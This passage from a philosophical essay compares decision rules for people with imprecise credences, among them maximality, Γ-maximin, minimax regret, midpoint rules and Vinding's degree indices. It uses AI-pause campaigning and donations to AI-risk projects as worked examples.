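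St Jules gives several examples of pairs that might do better. A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead people to eat more chicken, and vice versa, but running both campaigns could reduce consumption of both. Programmes that save lives could be paired with family planning, so that the total population changes little and the donor needn't know whether a larger population is good. St Jules warns that this second pair would have to be balanced carefully.

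### When the ranges are not enough

Nicolas Macé objected in 2025 to St Jules's original illustration, which treated the effects of each intervention as independent and gave each its own worst case. If a donor does this with A and B, each has a worst case of −1.2, so half of each also has a worst case of −1.2 and provides no hedge. More generally, an average of worst cases is positive only if at least one of them is positive. But then the donor could fund that intervention alone, which is already better than doing nothing on every function.

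St Jules agreed, at least where effects on people and on different animals can be added up on one scale. If a donor can't add them, because they are unsure how much a chicken's welfare counts compared with a person's, a portfolio might help even without offsetting. When the effects can be added, though, the projects must do worst under different probability functions for a portfolio to help. St Jules gave the example of two interventions that each range from −1 to 2 but always add up to 1, and admitted that such perfect offsetting is unrealistic.

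Imperfect offsetting can be enough. Suppose project A still depends on H, but project B does well if a different proposition K is false and badly if K is true. If k is the credence in K, half of each is worth

3 + 7(h − k)

When H and K are the same proposition, this is 3. Otherwise it stays positive as long as k exceeds h by no more than about 0.43 on every function. So the donor doesn't need precise credences in either proposition, but does need some reason to think that the two credences vary together. A donor who knows only that each project might do harm would be taking two risks by funding both, because they have no such reason.

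### An effect that nobody has modelled

Now suppose carrying out either project has a further effect that the model leaves out. Any new work on the problem might attract attention to AI and speed up its development, or bring in talented people who go on to do something useful. Suppose the EV of this effect is the same for both projects and can be anywhere from −5 to 5, whatever h is.

Half of each is now worth between −2 and 8, so it no longer dominates doing nothing. Changing the split doesn't help, because when h is 0.5 every split is worth 3 before the extra effect and −2 if that effect is −5. Under that credence function, doing nothing is the best option, so E-admissibility also permits it and, by Troffaes's proof, no lottery can dominate it.

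Whether doing nothing is permissible depends on the size of the extra effect. If the effect's EV never falls below −2.9, half of each is still worth at least 0.1, so maximality still forbids doing nothing. The critical value is −3, which would cancel the hedge's original value of 3.

Hedging removes uncertainty about H because H affects the value of the two projects in opposite directions. The unmodelled effect changes both in the same direction, so dividing the money between them removes none of the uncertainty it creates. To hedge against it, the donor would need a third project that does well on the functions where the effect is bad, which is difficult to choose without knowing what the effect is.

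How much this weakens the case against inaction depends on the donor's aims. A donor who wants to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years might have good reason to think the neglected effects are smaller than the modelled ones. But DiGiovanni argues that for an impartial altruist who counts the whole future, the neglected effects are large and could be good or bad. If he's right, the hedge doesn't rule out doing nothing for that altruist.

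Thornley's narrower claim, that some impartial preferences are justified, is harder to refute. Suppose a third project is worth 1 on every function before the extra effect, and shares that effect with A and B. An equal mixture of A and B is then better than the third project by 2 on every function, however bad the extra effect is. So the mixture can rule out a weak project without ruling out inaction. But this argument assumes that the extra effect is the same for all three projects, and DiGiovanni could reply that different projects would have different unforeseen consequences.

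### Choosing an option that is uniquely best somewhere

A dominating mixture may be hard to find. Long shows that it never needs more actions than there are possible states of the world, so two are enough when everything depends on whether H is true. With thousands of states to consider, the mixture could be extremely complicated. Thornley therefore proposes a rule that doesn't require anyone to find it:

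- it is wrong to choose a nowhere-optimal option;
- it is permissible to choose an option that is uniquely best on some function in the representor.

The second part follows from Dissent. If S alone has the highest EV on some function, then every other option is worse than S on that function, and so is every mixture that gives another option some chance. Because that function favours S over every alternative, the person can't be justified in preferring anything else to S.

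Thornley suggests finding such an option by taking the credences one would give if forced to name numbers and calculating which option has the highest EV on them. If several are tied, a tiny change to a credence, say from 80% to 79.999%, will usually break the tie. In the pause case, someone who would say 0.55 if pressed may support the pause, while someone with the same representor who would say 0.48 may oppose it.

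The rule doesn't cover options that are only ever tied for best. Suppose we add to Thornley's example an option that is certain to save 50 lives. It ties with both bets when p is 0.5 and is worse than one of them at every other value of p, so the rule neither forbids nor permits it.

People who think they may toss a coin between any two permissible options can also end up choosing a dominated one. Suppose the sure option saves 60 lives. It is then uniquely best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and each bet is uniquely best on other credence functions, so the rule permits all three. But a coin flip between the bets has an expected value of 50 lives on every function, so the sure option dominates it.

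Thornley concluded that clueless people should pick some probability function in their representor and maximise EV on it, and that this takes us "almost back" to the standard advice. In the same discussion, Kuutti Lappalainen objected that this overstated the similarity. Someone with precise credences has to use the same ones for every decision and can regard the chosen option as the best, whereas someone following Thornley's rule could use one function today and another tomorrow, and can say only that they haven't chosen against their reasons. Thornley agreed that "almost back" may have been an overstatement. Lappalainen also found it awkward that the rule gives less guidance the more clueless someone is, because with a wider representor, more options usually maximise EV on at least one function.

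Clifton's main objection, as quoted by Aldred and Tremlett, is that being uniquely best on one function is "a very thin form of support". Someone's representor might contain one function on which staying at a relatively responsible AI company is their best option, and another on which staying is terrible and they should leave and push for a pause. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views. If common-sense morality strongly favours a nowhere-optimal action, and every action that is best on some function is disastrous on another, Clifton thinks the nowhere-optimal action should at least be permissible.

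Thornley accepts this. In his view, the rule covers only what a concern for consequences permits, and an action it rules out can still be permissible once other moral views are taken into account. He compares such an action to refusing to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people, which a consequentialist would call wrong but which may be permissible overall. This answers the objection but makes the rule less important in practice, because a person who gives some weight to honesty or to their professional duties can't conclude from the rule alone that they must act.

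### Comparing $5 with $4.99 and $5.01

The rule is useful only if people can recognise nowhere-optimal options. Thornley's example is a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish. He argues that $5 is the best option on some function only if ideal reflection on the donor's present evidence could lead them to rate $5 above both $4.99 and $5.01. That seems to require believing in a threshold at $5, where a cent less would fail to trigger an effect and a cent more would be wasted. Thornley thinks nobody could reach that belief by reflection alone, so the donation is nowhere-optimal and some mixed action dominates it. He recommends testing any action by asking whether reflection could lead us to rate it above all its close variants.

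A commenter found a flaw in the test. An option is nowhere-optimal only if, on every function, some other option is strictly better, and the test doesn't establish this. If the donor thinks a cent makes no difference, the $5 donation is neither better nor worse than one a cent larger or smaller, so it may still be tied for best. Under a corrected test, an action would pass if reflection could lead us to rate it *no worse* than its variants, and the $5 donation does pass.

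Thornley conceded the point. He had assumed that if an option is never uniquely best, and is worse than something on at least one function, then some mixed action is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. The option that saves 50 lives for sure is a counterexample, because no lottery between the bets improves on it in this way. He switched to asking directly whether reflection could lead him to judge that an action has the highest EV, alone or tied, of all his options. He still thinks the answer for his $5 donation is no, but admits this test is much harder to apply.

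Ties are especially likely when it's unresolved whether a donation helps, as in the cases considered here. Suppose each extra cent does the same amount of good or harm, and the representor contains some functions on which a cent does good and others on which it does harm. If the representor is convex, it also contains a function on which a cent is worth exactly nothing, so $4.99, $5 and $5.01 are equally good on that function. Comparing a $5 donation with slightly larger and smaller ones therefore can't show that it is nowhere-optimal. Showing that would require a different kind of alternative that is better than the donation on that function.

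Thornley's claim about thresholds is also too strong. If the returns to giving diminish smoothly, the best amount on a given function is the one at which the benefit of the last cent equals its cost. Suppose donating x dollars is worth 2a√x − x, where a measures how effective the charity is. The best amount is then a² dollars. If a ranges from 1 to 5, the best amount ranges from $1 to $25, and it is exactly $5 when a = √5, even though there is no threshold.

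Clifton and Buhler worried instead that the test would rule out nearly everything. For any donation, there is another that differs by one cent, and real policies can vary in far more ways. Thornley replied that extreme actions survive, since a person who gives away all their money can't give more. But that person could still give it a millisecond earlier or later, and Thornley accepts that even this donation might fail the test if actions are described finely enough. He thinks choosing wrongly in this way is inevitable and forgivable because our minds are limited.

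He also points out that, with finitely many options, at least one must be best on each function. This guarantees that the rule permits some option, but it doesn't show which ones are permitted. People with precise credences can't list all their options either, and they manage by comparing a few and accepting a small error. That seems reasonable here too. If a mixture beats a donation by only the value of a fraction of a cent, calling the donation impermissible gives the donor little practical guidance.

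### After the coin lands

Clifton doubts that a consequentialist with imprecise credences has to prefer mixtures. Suppose the person in Thornley's example flips the coin and it lands heads, so the plan is to choose 100-If-True. This bet doesn't dominate 1-For-Sure, so they have no preference between following the plan and saving one life. The same would be true if the coin had landed tails. They preferred the coin flip beforehand, even though they knew they would lose that preference however it landed. Clifton thinks nobody should be required to prefer a mixture of A and B to C if they prefer neither A nor B to C.

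*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls a closely related principle Negative Dominance: if a person doesn't prefer any possible outcome of one lottery to any possible outcome of another, they don't prefer the first lottery. This principle conflicts with reasoning from expectations. In one of the paper's examples, a lottery gives equal chances of (4, −2) and (−2, 4), where the two numbers measure different things the person cares about. The lottery looks attractive because it averages 1 on both measures, but a person who doesn't prefer either outcome to the alternative can't prefer the lottery without violating Negative Dominance.

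One could also respond by giving up incomparability. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) shows that Negative Dominance and Personal Good, a principle about the prospects of individual people, are together incompatible with various forms of incomplete value. The two principles also conflict with each other in some cases involving infinite or unboundedly large populations, even if all values are comparable. At least one of them therefore has exceptions, which weakens the case for treating Negative Dominance as certain.

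Howard Raiffa suggested in 1961 that people who dislike unknown odds should want to randomise, because a fair coin turns unknown odds into known ones. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey show in *Randomization and Dynamic Consistency* that a person whose preferences are consistent over time will be indifferent to randomising before the uncertainty is resolved. Their theorem concerns people who dislike unknown odds, not people who can't compare their options, but it supports Clifton's suspicion that people who prefer the coin flip also fail to stick to plans.

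Thornley replies that his rule never tells anyone to flip a coin, because a mixture of different actions is never uniquely best on any function. He uses mixtures only to rule out other options. He also offers a counterexample to Clifton's principle. Suppose A gives a benefit to Amy, while B and C are the same act of giving it to Bobby. An impartial person prefers neither A nor B to C, but might prefer flipping a coin between A and B to C because the flip is fairer. The counterexample refutes the principle as worded, but it doesn't help much with the lives example, where fairness isn't the reason for flipping.

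Thornley himself points out a stranger consequence of preferring mixtures. Take projects A and B from the hedge and add a third, C, which is worth −1 on every function. A lottery with a 70% chance of C and a 15% chance each of A and B is worth

0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.2

on every function. It dominates doing nothing, although it will most likely lead to a project that doing nothing dominates. A 70% chance of losing 1 is not strange in itself, since people with precise credences accept bets like this all the time. What is odd is that the person doesn't prefer any of the three possible results to doing nothing.

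Clifton offers no alternative and expects any repair to have serious drawbacks. If there were an alternative, he says, only a weaker argument against nowhere-optimal options would remain, and he isn't yet convinced there is anything wrong with choosing them. Thornley answers that avoiding the preference for mixtures means giving up Dissent, Unanimity or Justification.

One proposal from the discussion gives up Unanimity, at least for the original representor. It enlarges the representor so that the person's current expectations match what they expect to think after the toss. In Thornley's example, it adds a function on which the credence in X is 0.005 if the coin lands heads and 0.995 if it lands tails. On that function, each bet is worth only 0.5 lives by the time the person takes it, so the coin flip is worth 0.5 lives and no longer dominates 1-For-Sure.

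Thornley objects that no amount of reflection would lead someone to think that a fair coin is so closely connected to X. A representor is supposed to contain the functions that reflection could lead to, and the extra functions aren't among them. Defenders can answer that these functions describe how the person should choose, not what they believe. If people know they will later judge both options permissible, perhaps they should judge both permissible now. The proposal might also add so much imprecision that options unrelated to coins become incomparable.

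None of this affects a donor who splits a budget. Funding half of A and half of B is a single choice, worth +3 whether or not H is true, and it never leaves the donor with only one project to carry out, as a coin toss does. Adding functions that link H to a coin doesn't change that value. The portfolio is therefore a better argument against doing nothing than the coin flip is, as long as the projects can be divided and the donor can commit to both at once. A person deciding whether to take a job at an AI company usually can't split the choice this way.

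### Mixtures nobody has thought of

Lappalainen objected that a dominating mixture can rule out an option only if the mixture is available to the person choosing. Suppose the person can also look for mixtures and then choose again. If they expect to find a good one, looking should be better than the nowhere-optimal option, so ordinary maximality will forbid that option. If they don't expect to find one, Lappalainen sees nothing wrong with choosing the nowhere-optimal option.

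Thornley replied with a case in which someone sees two options, A and B, neither of which dominates the other. They remember facing the same decision before and noticing a third option that dominated B but not A, but they can't remember what it was. Choosing B still seems wrong. Lappalainen shared this intuition and withdrew the objection in its original form, but remained suspicious of the intuition. The intuition depends on the assumptions that there is one true menu, of which the person can see only a part, and that dominance on the true menu should determine which of the visible options they may choose.

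The forgetful person can easily avoid the mistake by choosing A, which is still available and which nothing they remember counts against. A donor who realises that doing nothing is nowhere-optimal can also avoid it without finding the dominating mixture, by choosing any option that is best on some function. But to know that doing nothing is nowhere-optimal, the donor must make a judgement about every function in the representor, including those on which an unmodelled effect makes every known project harmful.

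## Stricter rules: worst case, regret, midpoint and degrees

Maximality and E-admissibility depend only on how the options rank on each probability function, and they permit all three options in the basic pause example. Some other rules also depend on how far ahead an option is, and these usually permit only one. They can therefore give a definite answer about the pause, but the answer varies with the rule.

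### The pause under three more rules

Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) requires choosing the option whose lowest EV on any function in the representor is highest. Troffaes compares the decision to a game against nature, in which nature picks whichever function is worst for the player. Supporting the pause has a lowest EV of −0.1, opposing it has a lowest EV of −0.3, and doing nothing has an EV of 0 on every function, so Γ-maximin requires doing nothing.

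Minimax regret uses a different quantity. An option's regret on a function is the amount by which it falls short of the best option there:

regret of a on Pr = highest EV in the menu on Pr − EV(a) on Pr

Minimax regret requires the option whose largest regret is smallest. When q (the credence that a pause would lower the risk) is 0.45, opposing is best, with a value of 0.1, so supporting has a regret of 0.2 and doing nothing a regret of 0.1. When q is 0.65, supporting is best, with a value of 0.3, so opposing has a regret of 0.6 and doing nothing a regret of 0.3. Supporting has the smallest maximum regret, 0.2, so the rule requires it.

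The third rule adapts a proposal that the economist Leonid Hurwicz made in 1951 for choices under complete ignorance. In the version Bradley describes, each option gets a score

H(a) = α × lowest EV + (1 − α) × highest EV

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures pessimism. Setting α to 1 gives Γ-maximin. Setting it to one half gives the midpoint rule, which ranks options by the middle of their EV ranges. Supporting has a midpoint of 0.1, so the midpoint rule requires it.

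| Rule | Support | Oppose | Do nothing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | undominated | undominated | undominated | Permits all three |
| E-admissibility | best when q is above 0.5 | best when q is below 0.5 | tied for best at q = 0.5 | Permits all three |
| Γ-maximin (lowest EV) | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | Requires doing nothing |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Requires supporting |
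| Midpoint (middle of the EV range) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | Requires supporting |

Every row uses the same credences and payoffs, so whether a rule requires supporting or doing nothing depends on how it treats the range of credences. Under Hurwicz's rule, supporting scores 0.3 − 0.4α and doing nothing scores 0, so the rule requires supporting if α is below 0.75 and doing nothing if α is above it. Evidence about AI, such as facts about alignment or chip supply, doesn't determine whether α should be 0.7 or 0.8.

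Suppose a person is completely ignorant, so that q could be anything from 0 to 1. The midpoint rule then permits all three options, since each has a midpoint of 0. But Γ-maximin still requires doing nothing, and so does minimax regret, because doing nothing has a largest regret of 1 and each campaign has one of 2. These requirements can't come from the person's evidence, because the person has none. Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility permit fewer options as a person's beliefs become more definite, whereas Γ-maximin usually selects a single option even for someone who knows nothing.

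### The price of pessimism

If doing nothing counts as 0 and every action is sign-ambiguous, Γ-maximin requires doing nothing, however much good the actions might do. It forbids supporting the pause even when q ranges from 0.4999 to 0.99 and supporting it can lose at most 0.0002. Maximality permits standing by in the case of the people facing a lifetime of torture, but Γ-maximin requires it. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit this much pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

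Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin defend a version of the worst-case rule that also depends on how reliable each function is. If someone judged the functions with q below 0.51 too unreliable to use, the lowest EV of supporting would be 0.02, and the rule would require supporting.

Γ-maximin might still appeal to cautious people, since it seems to favour leaving things alone. But this depends on measuring every option against doing nothing. Suppose we count total EV instead, including the background risk of catastrophe that the world faces whatever this person does. The functions most favourable to a pause may well be the ones on which alignment is hardest, and on those the background risk is high too. Let the background be worth 0 when q is 0.45 and −1 when q is 0.65, changing evenly in between:

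| Option | Total EV at q = 0.45 | Total EV at q = 0.65 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Oppose | 0.1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Γ-maximin now requires supporting the pause. In another version, the background is worst where a pause is most likely to backfire, with a value of −1 at q = 0.45 and 0 at q = 0.65. The lowest totals are then −1.1 for supporting, −0.9 for opposing and −1 for doing nothing, so the rule requires opposing. The person's influence on the world is the same in all these versions. Bradley counts this kind of reversal against the rule because it violates independence, the principle that something common to every option shouldn't affect the choice between them. Γ-maximin also isn't really a rule of caution about intervening, because a person who applies it to the total has to campaign for whatever helps most in the worst scenario.

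Bradley adds a small sure payment to the earlier £1 bet that a coin of unknown bias lands heads ten times in a row, and again compares it with the £1 bet on a single toss. If the payment is a penny, the lowest EV is 1p for the bet on ten heads and 0 for the bet on a single toss, so Γ-maximin requires betting on ten heads, which is another odd verdict. The largest regret is about 69p for the bet on ten heads and 1p for the bet on a single toss, so minimax regret correctly selects the single toss.

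### Paying not to know

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe a case in which a person who follows Γ-maximin would pay to avoid information. Two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

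However the marbles are divided, the credence in black should be 0.5, so the bet has an EV of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the person should take it. If the person first learns which urn the coin selected, that urn might hold any number of black marbles, so their credence in black could be anything from 0 to 1. The EV of the bet then runs from −1 to 3, and Γ-maximin requires refusing the bet, whichever urn was selected. Someone who foresees this expects 1 without the information and 0 with it, so they will pay any price below 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

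Mogensen reports that Weatherson, in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, showed that Γ-maximin also violates a principle called restricted conglomerability. Under this principle, if you will prefer a to b whether you learn that some proposition is true or that it is false, you must already prefer a to b. The same bet illustrates the violation, because the person at the urns prefers taking it now but will prefer refusing it whichever urn they learn the coin selected.

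The problem arises because the probability function that counts as the worst changes with what the pessimist learns. After learning which of the two urns the marble comes from, the pessimist fears that all ten white marbles are in that urn. This fear can't be correct for both urns. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* describes the same inconsistency in worst-case rules more generally. The best plan made in advance may prescribe one act after a certain observation, even though a different act is best once that observation has been made. This can't happen to someone with a single probability function.

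Like Γ-maximin, maximality can allow an agent to avoid free information, but Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires it, and they prefer rules of that kind. A rule that can require paying to avoid information seems hard to accept for someone whose job is to investigate an uncertain risk.

### Regret and the menu

Minimax regret depends only on the differences between options, so adding the same background to all of them never changes the result. But the result can depend on which options are available. Suppose the range for q extends down to 0.42, the value that someone might hesitate to include. At the bottom of the range, opposing the pause is then worth 0.16 and supporting it is worth −0.16. The largest regret of supporting becomes 0.32, while that of doing nothing is still 0.3, so minimax regret now requires doing nothing.

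Now suppose this person can't oppose the pause. Doing nothing is then the best alternative at the bottom of the range, so the largest regret of supporting the pause falls to 0.16, and the rule requires supporting it. A charity employee who can't campaign against the pause must therefore campaign for it, while a freelance writer with the same beliefs must do nothing because the writer could campaign against it, even though neither of them would.

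In Bradley's example of this, one bet on a coin of unknown bias gains £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, and another has these payoffs reversed. If only one bet is available, taking it has a largest regret of £5 and refusing it has one of £10, so minimax regret requires taking it. If both are available, each bet has a largest regret of £15 and refusing still has one of £10, so the rule requires refusing. But at every bias, at least one bet has an EV of £2.50 or more, while refusing has an EV of zero and is therefore nowhere-optimal. Minimax regret thus also requires the one option that E-admissibility forbids.

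Minimax regret also favours half measures when they are possible. With the original range of 0.45 to 0.65, a campaigner who puts in half the effort for half the effect has an EV between −0.05 and 0.15. The regret is 0.15 at both ends of the range, compared with a maximum of 0.2 for full effort, so the rule requires half effort. This is sensible when a budget can be divided, but a person who must vote for or against a pause cannot choose a half measure.

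### The midpoint and false precision

Elga objects that the midpoint rule brings back the precision that imprecise credences were meant to avoid. Someone whose credence runs from 10% to 80% has to bet exactly like someone with a credence of 45%. In the pause example, the rule treats the range from 0.45 to 0.65 as a credence of 0.55, so supporting has an EV of 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. It's unclear why evidence too thin to justify a credence of 0.55 should justify acting on one.

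Magnus Vinding, who uses midpoints in his own proposal, defends them as a way to limit error. The midpoint for supporting the pause, 0.1, is within 0.2 of the EV on every function. Any other estimate could be further off; an estimate of 0, for example, would be off by 0.3 if the top of the range is right. He also argues that choosing a point above the middle would build in optimism, and choosing one below it would build in pessimism.

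The midpoints of EVs are also less arbitrary than those of credences, because they stay the same when we switch from probabilities to odds. But the rule uses only the two ends of the EV range. If an action has an EV of −1 on one credence function and 1 on a hundred others, the midpoint is 0, and it would still be 0 if a hundred functions gave −1 and only one gave 1.

### Vinding's degrees

Vinding's proposal tied for second place in the competition that Thornley won, Aldred and Tremlett report. He objects to maximality's sudden jumps between a strict preference and no ranking at all, and thinks one action can be better than another *to a degree*. For an action whose EV is above that of doing nothing on some functions and below it on others, he suggests the index

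D = (inf + sup) / (sup − inf)

where inf and sup are the bottom and top of the range of EVs, with doing nothing at 0. The index is the share of the range above zero minus the share below it. Supporting the pause has a range from −0.1 to 0.3, of which three quarters is above zero, so

D = (−0.1 + 0.3) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5

D is 1 if the whole range is above zero and −1 if the whole range is below zero. The next table shows how D changes with the person's credences.

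| Range for q | EV(support) | Maximality | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.55 | −0.3 to 0.1 | Permits all three | −0.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Permits all three | 0.5 |
| 0.45 to 0.99 | −0.1 to 0.98 | Permits all three | 0.81 |
| 0.4999 to 0.99 | −0.0002 to 0.98 | Permits all three | 0.9996 |
| 0.5001 to 0.99 | 0.0002 to 0.98 | Requires supporting | 1 |

Maximality gives the same verdict in the first four rows and a different one in the last. D changes from each row to the next, but only slightly between the last two. D also declines gradually as the time horizon lengthens. In the earlier example, where the intervention has a sure benefit of 1 and later effects of up to 0.1 a year in either direction, D after t years is 10/t for t above 10, which is 0.91 at eleven years, 0.5 at twenty and 0.1 at a hundred.

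D can't rank several actions, though. An action worth between 0.001 and 0.002 has a D of 1, and one worth between −0.001 and a billion has a D slightly below 1, but hardly anyone would choose the first. For comparing two options, Vinding therefore suggests a second index. If one option dominates the other, it is fully favoured. Otherwise

CD(A, B) = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

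Suppose A's EVs run from −1 to 100 and B's from −100 to 1. The midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5, and each range has a half-width of 50.5, so CD is 99/101, or about 0.98. Maximality would leave the options unranked unless A had the higher EV on every function.

The sign of CD matters more than its size in determining what a person must do. If the person has to choose the favoured option, CD gives the same result as the midpoint rule, except where dominance breaks a tie. Vinding suggests using the size to decide how heavily to bet on an option and how much effort to put into further research. This could help a donor who can divide money between projects, but it's less clear what a degree of 0.5 would mean for someone deciding whether to sign a petition.

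Both indices depend only on the ends of a range, so neither distinguishes a single dissenting function from widespread dissent. Vinding acknowledges this and suggests adding information about which functions have better support. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends a decision rule that gives a person's confidence in their beliefs a separate role. Defenders of maximality who appeal to incompleteness would deny that the remaining functions differ in support.

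### Adding the same background to both options

Jesse Clifton's main formal objection is that CD violates independence. Vinding himself gives an example with four functions, which assign A and B the EVs below. Z is a background prospect that the choice doesn't affect, such as the value of events elsewhere in the universe.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
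| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A + Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B + Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

A's midpoint is 0 and B's is −1, so CD(A, B) is 1/2. With the background included, the midpoints swap and CD(A + Z, B + Z) is −1/2. The difference between A and B on each function is the same as before. The sign changes only because the background changes which functions set the ends of the ranges.

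Vinding answers that a reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, since CD always agrees with dominance. He agrees that it is highly implausible for a shared background to change which *outcome* is better. But CD compares expectations about total outcomes, and he thinks a background can reasonably affect those expectations differently for different actions. He adds that the fair test is whether such a reversal is worse than what maximality permits in the torture case.

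That is a reasonable way to compare the two rules, but accepting the reversal creates a serious problem for an impartial altruist. The total value of the universe includes a great deal that no campaigner can influence. Suppose the EV of that part could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, whatever q is. Supporting the pause then has a total EV between −1,000.1 and 1,000.3. The degree to which CD favours it over doing nothing falls from 0.5 to 0.1/2,000.2, or about 0.00005, only because we counted things the pause can't affect. Vinding could avoid this by measuring every option relative to doing nothing, but he would then need a reason for choosing that baseline.

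Clifton would rather look at the midpoint of the *differences* between two options, which a shared background can't alter. In the four-function example, A minus B is 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the midpoint is 0 and neither option is favoured. With only two options this amounts to minimax regret. With three, the pairwise comparisons can run in a circle:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
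| Project A | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Project B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minus B, B minus doing nothing, and doing nothing minus A each range from −1 to 2, so the rule favours A over B, B over doing nothing, and doing nothing over A. A person who refuses any option that loses a comparison has nothing left to choose. Clifton knows that the rule can produce cycles, and isn't sure that graded preferences have to avoid them.

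### Preference as a yes-or-no matter

Mogensen, another of the competition's judges, was unsure how to understand degrees of preference. In comments that Aldred and Tremlett quote, he says maximality is meant to settle whether A should be weakly preferred to B, meaning that A ranks at least as high as B. That question seems to have a yes-or-no answer, unless a claim like "A is weakly preferred to B" can be partly true.

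Two of Vinding's points could form a reply. Beliefs come in degrees because evidence does, and he sees no principled reason why evaluations of actions shouldn't too. He also distinguishes permission from the balance of reasons, so a rule can permit two options even though we have more reason to choose one of them. On this view, D and CD measure the balance of reasons, and Mogensen's question is about something else.

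This explains the degrees but doesn't derive a requirement from them. Someone who says that supporting a pause is better to degree 0.5 still has to decide whether doing nothing is permissible, and any cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.9, would bring back the kind of jump that Vinding criticises. Clifton proposes that "better" might be vague, with no sharp boundary between cases where one option is better and cases where the options are unranked. He admits that people would still have to draw an arbitrary line when they act.

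### Vague degrees

DiGiovanni partly sympathizes with the criticism of maximality, but doubts that degrees would help an impartial altruist. When he tries to weigh all the consequences of an action, including those nobody has thought of, he sees no reason to think either end of the range is further from zero than the other. Clifton also thinks the boundaries of our representors are hopelessly fuzzy in practice.

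Suppose someone can say only that the range for q starts between 0.30 and 0.45 and ends between 0.55 and 0.70. The lowest EV of supporting the pause is then between −0.4 and −0.1, and the highest is between 0.1 and 0.4. D could be anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the person can't say whether supporting the pause is to some degree better or to some degree worse than doing nothing.

Vinding accepts that this can happen but says the approach leaves fewer comparisons unsettled than maximality does. He recommends comparing strategies that differ greatly, because the gap between their EVs may grow while the vagueness stays about the same. He adds that small improvements still count. If supporting the pause has a side benefit worth 0.05 on every function, the possible values of D rise to between −0.4 and 0.8. DiGiovanni replies that when our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, the degrees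 become so vague that the original problem returns. He thinks the burden of proof is on those who claim that a particular pair of strategies avoids this problem.

The numbers support Vinding's claim that his approach needs less to settle a comparison. Wherever the vague endpoints lie, a side benefit of more than 0.15 would make D positive, but it would have to exceed 0.4 for supporting to be better than doing nothing on every function. Both figures assume a benefit whose long-run value is certain, so the lower threshold doesn't help an altruist who can't find such a benefit.

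## Choosing more than once: plans, learning and waiting

The rules compared so far apply to a single choice, but someone worried about catastrophe makes many choices and learns between them. A rule that permits doing nothing on each occasion may also permit a series of choices that is plainly worse than another available series. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject imprecise credences. Others apply the rules to whole plans, which can rule out more options than applying them to one act at a time.

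### Elga's two bets

Elga imagines offering someone two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and won't learn anything about H or change their mind about it in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

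Suppose the person's credence in H, written h, runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The EVs in dollars are

EV(A) = 15(1 − h) − 10h = 15 − 25h

EV(B) = 15h − 10(1 − h) = 25h − 10

Bet A is worth 12.5 at the bottom of the range and −5 at the top, and Bet B is worth −7.5 and 10. Neither bet is better than refusing it across the whole range, so maximality permits the person to refuse A and then refuse B. E-admissibility gives the same verdict because each choice has only two options. The person may therefore end up with nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed $5.

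Rationality doesn't require taking both bets. Someone with a precise credence of 0.9 in H expects $12.50 from B alone, more than the $5 from taking both. But A is worth taking whenever h is below 0.6 and B whenever h is above 0.4, so anyone with a precise credence will want at least one of them. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences.

The two projects in the earlier hedge raise the same problem if a donor considers them months apart and could fund each in full. Funding both is worth 6 on every function, yet maximality permits the donor to turn down the first and then the second.

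Γ-maximin avoids this result. Elga first listed a version of it among the rules that fail, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Someone who follows Γ-maximin and looks ahead knows that after refusing A they would also refuse B, because B alone could be worth −7.5. After accepting A they would accept B, because that secures $5 while A alone could be worth −5. The first choice is therefore between $0 and $5, so they take both bets. The rule's known drawback is that it can require people to pay to avoid information. Looking ahead doesn't help a follower of maximality in the same way, because maximality permits either response to B whatever they did about A.

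### Judging whole plans

Maximality gives a better result if we apply it once, to the four plans available at the start.

| Plan | EV at h = 0.1 | EV at h = 0.5 | EV at h = 0.8 | Best when h is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Take A only | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 | below 0.4 |
| Take B only | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | above 0.6 |
| Take neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |

Taking both bets dominates taking neither, so maximality applied to the whole sequence forbids taking neither. It permits the other three plans, so it doesn't require either bet in particular.

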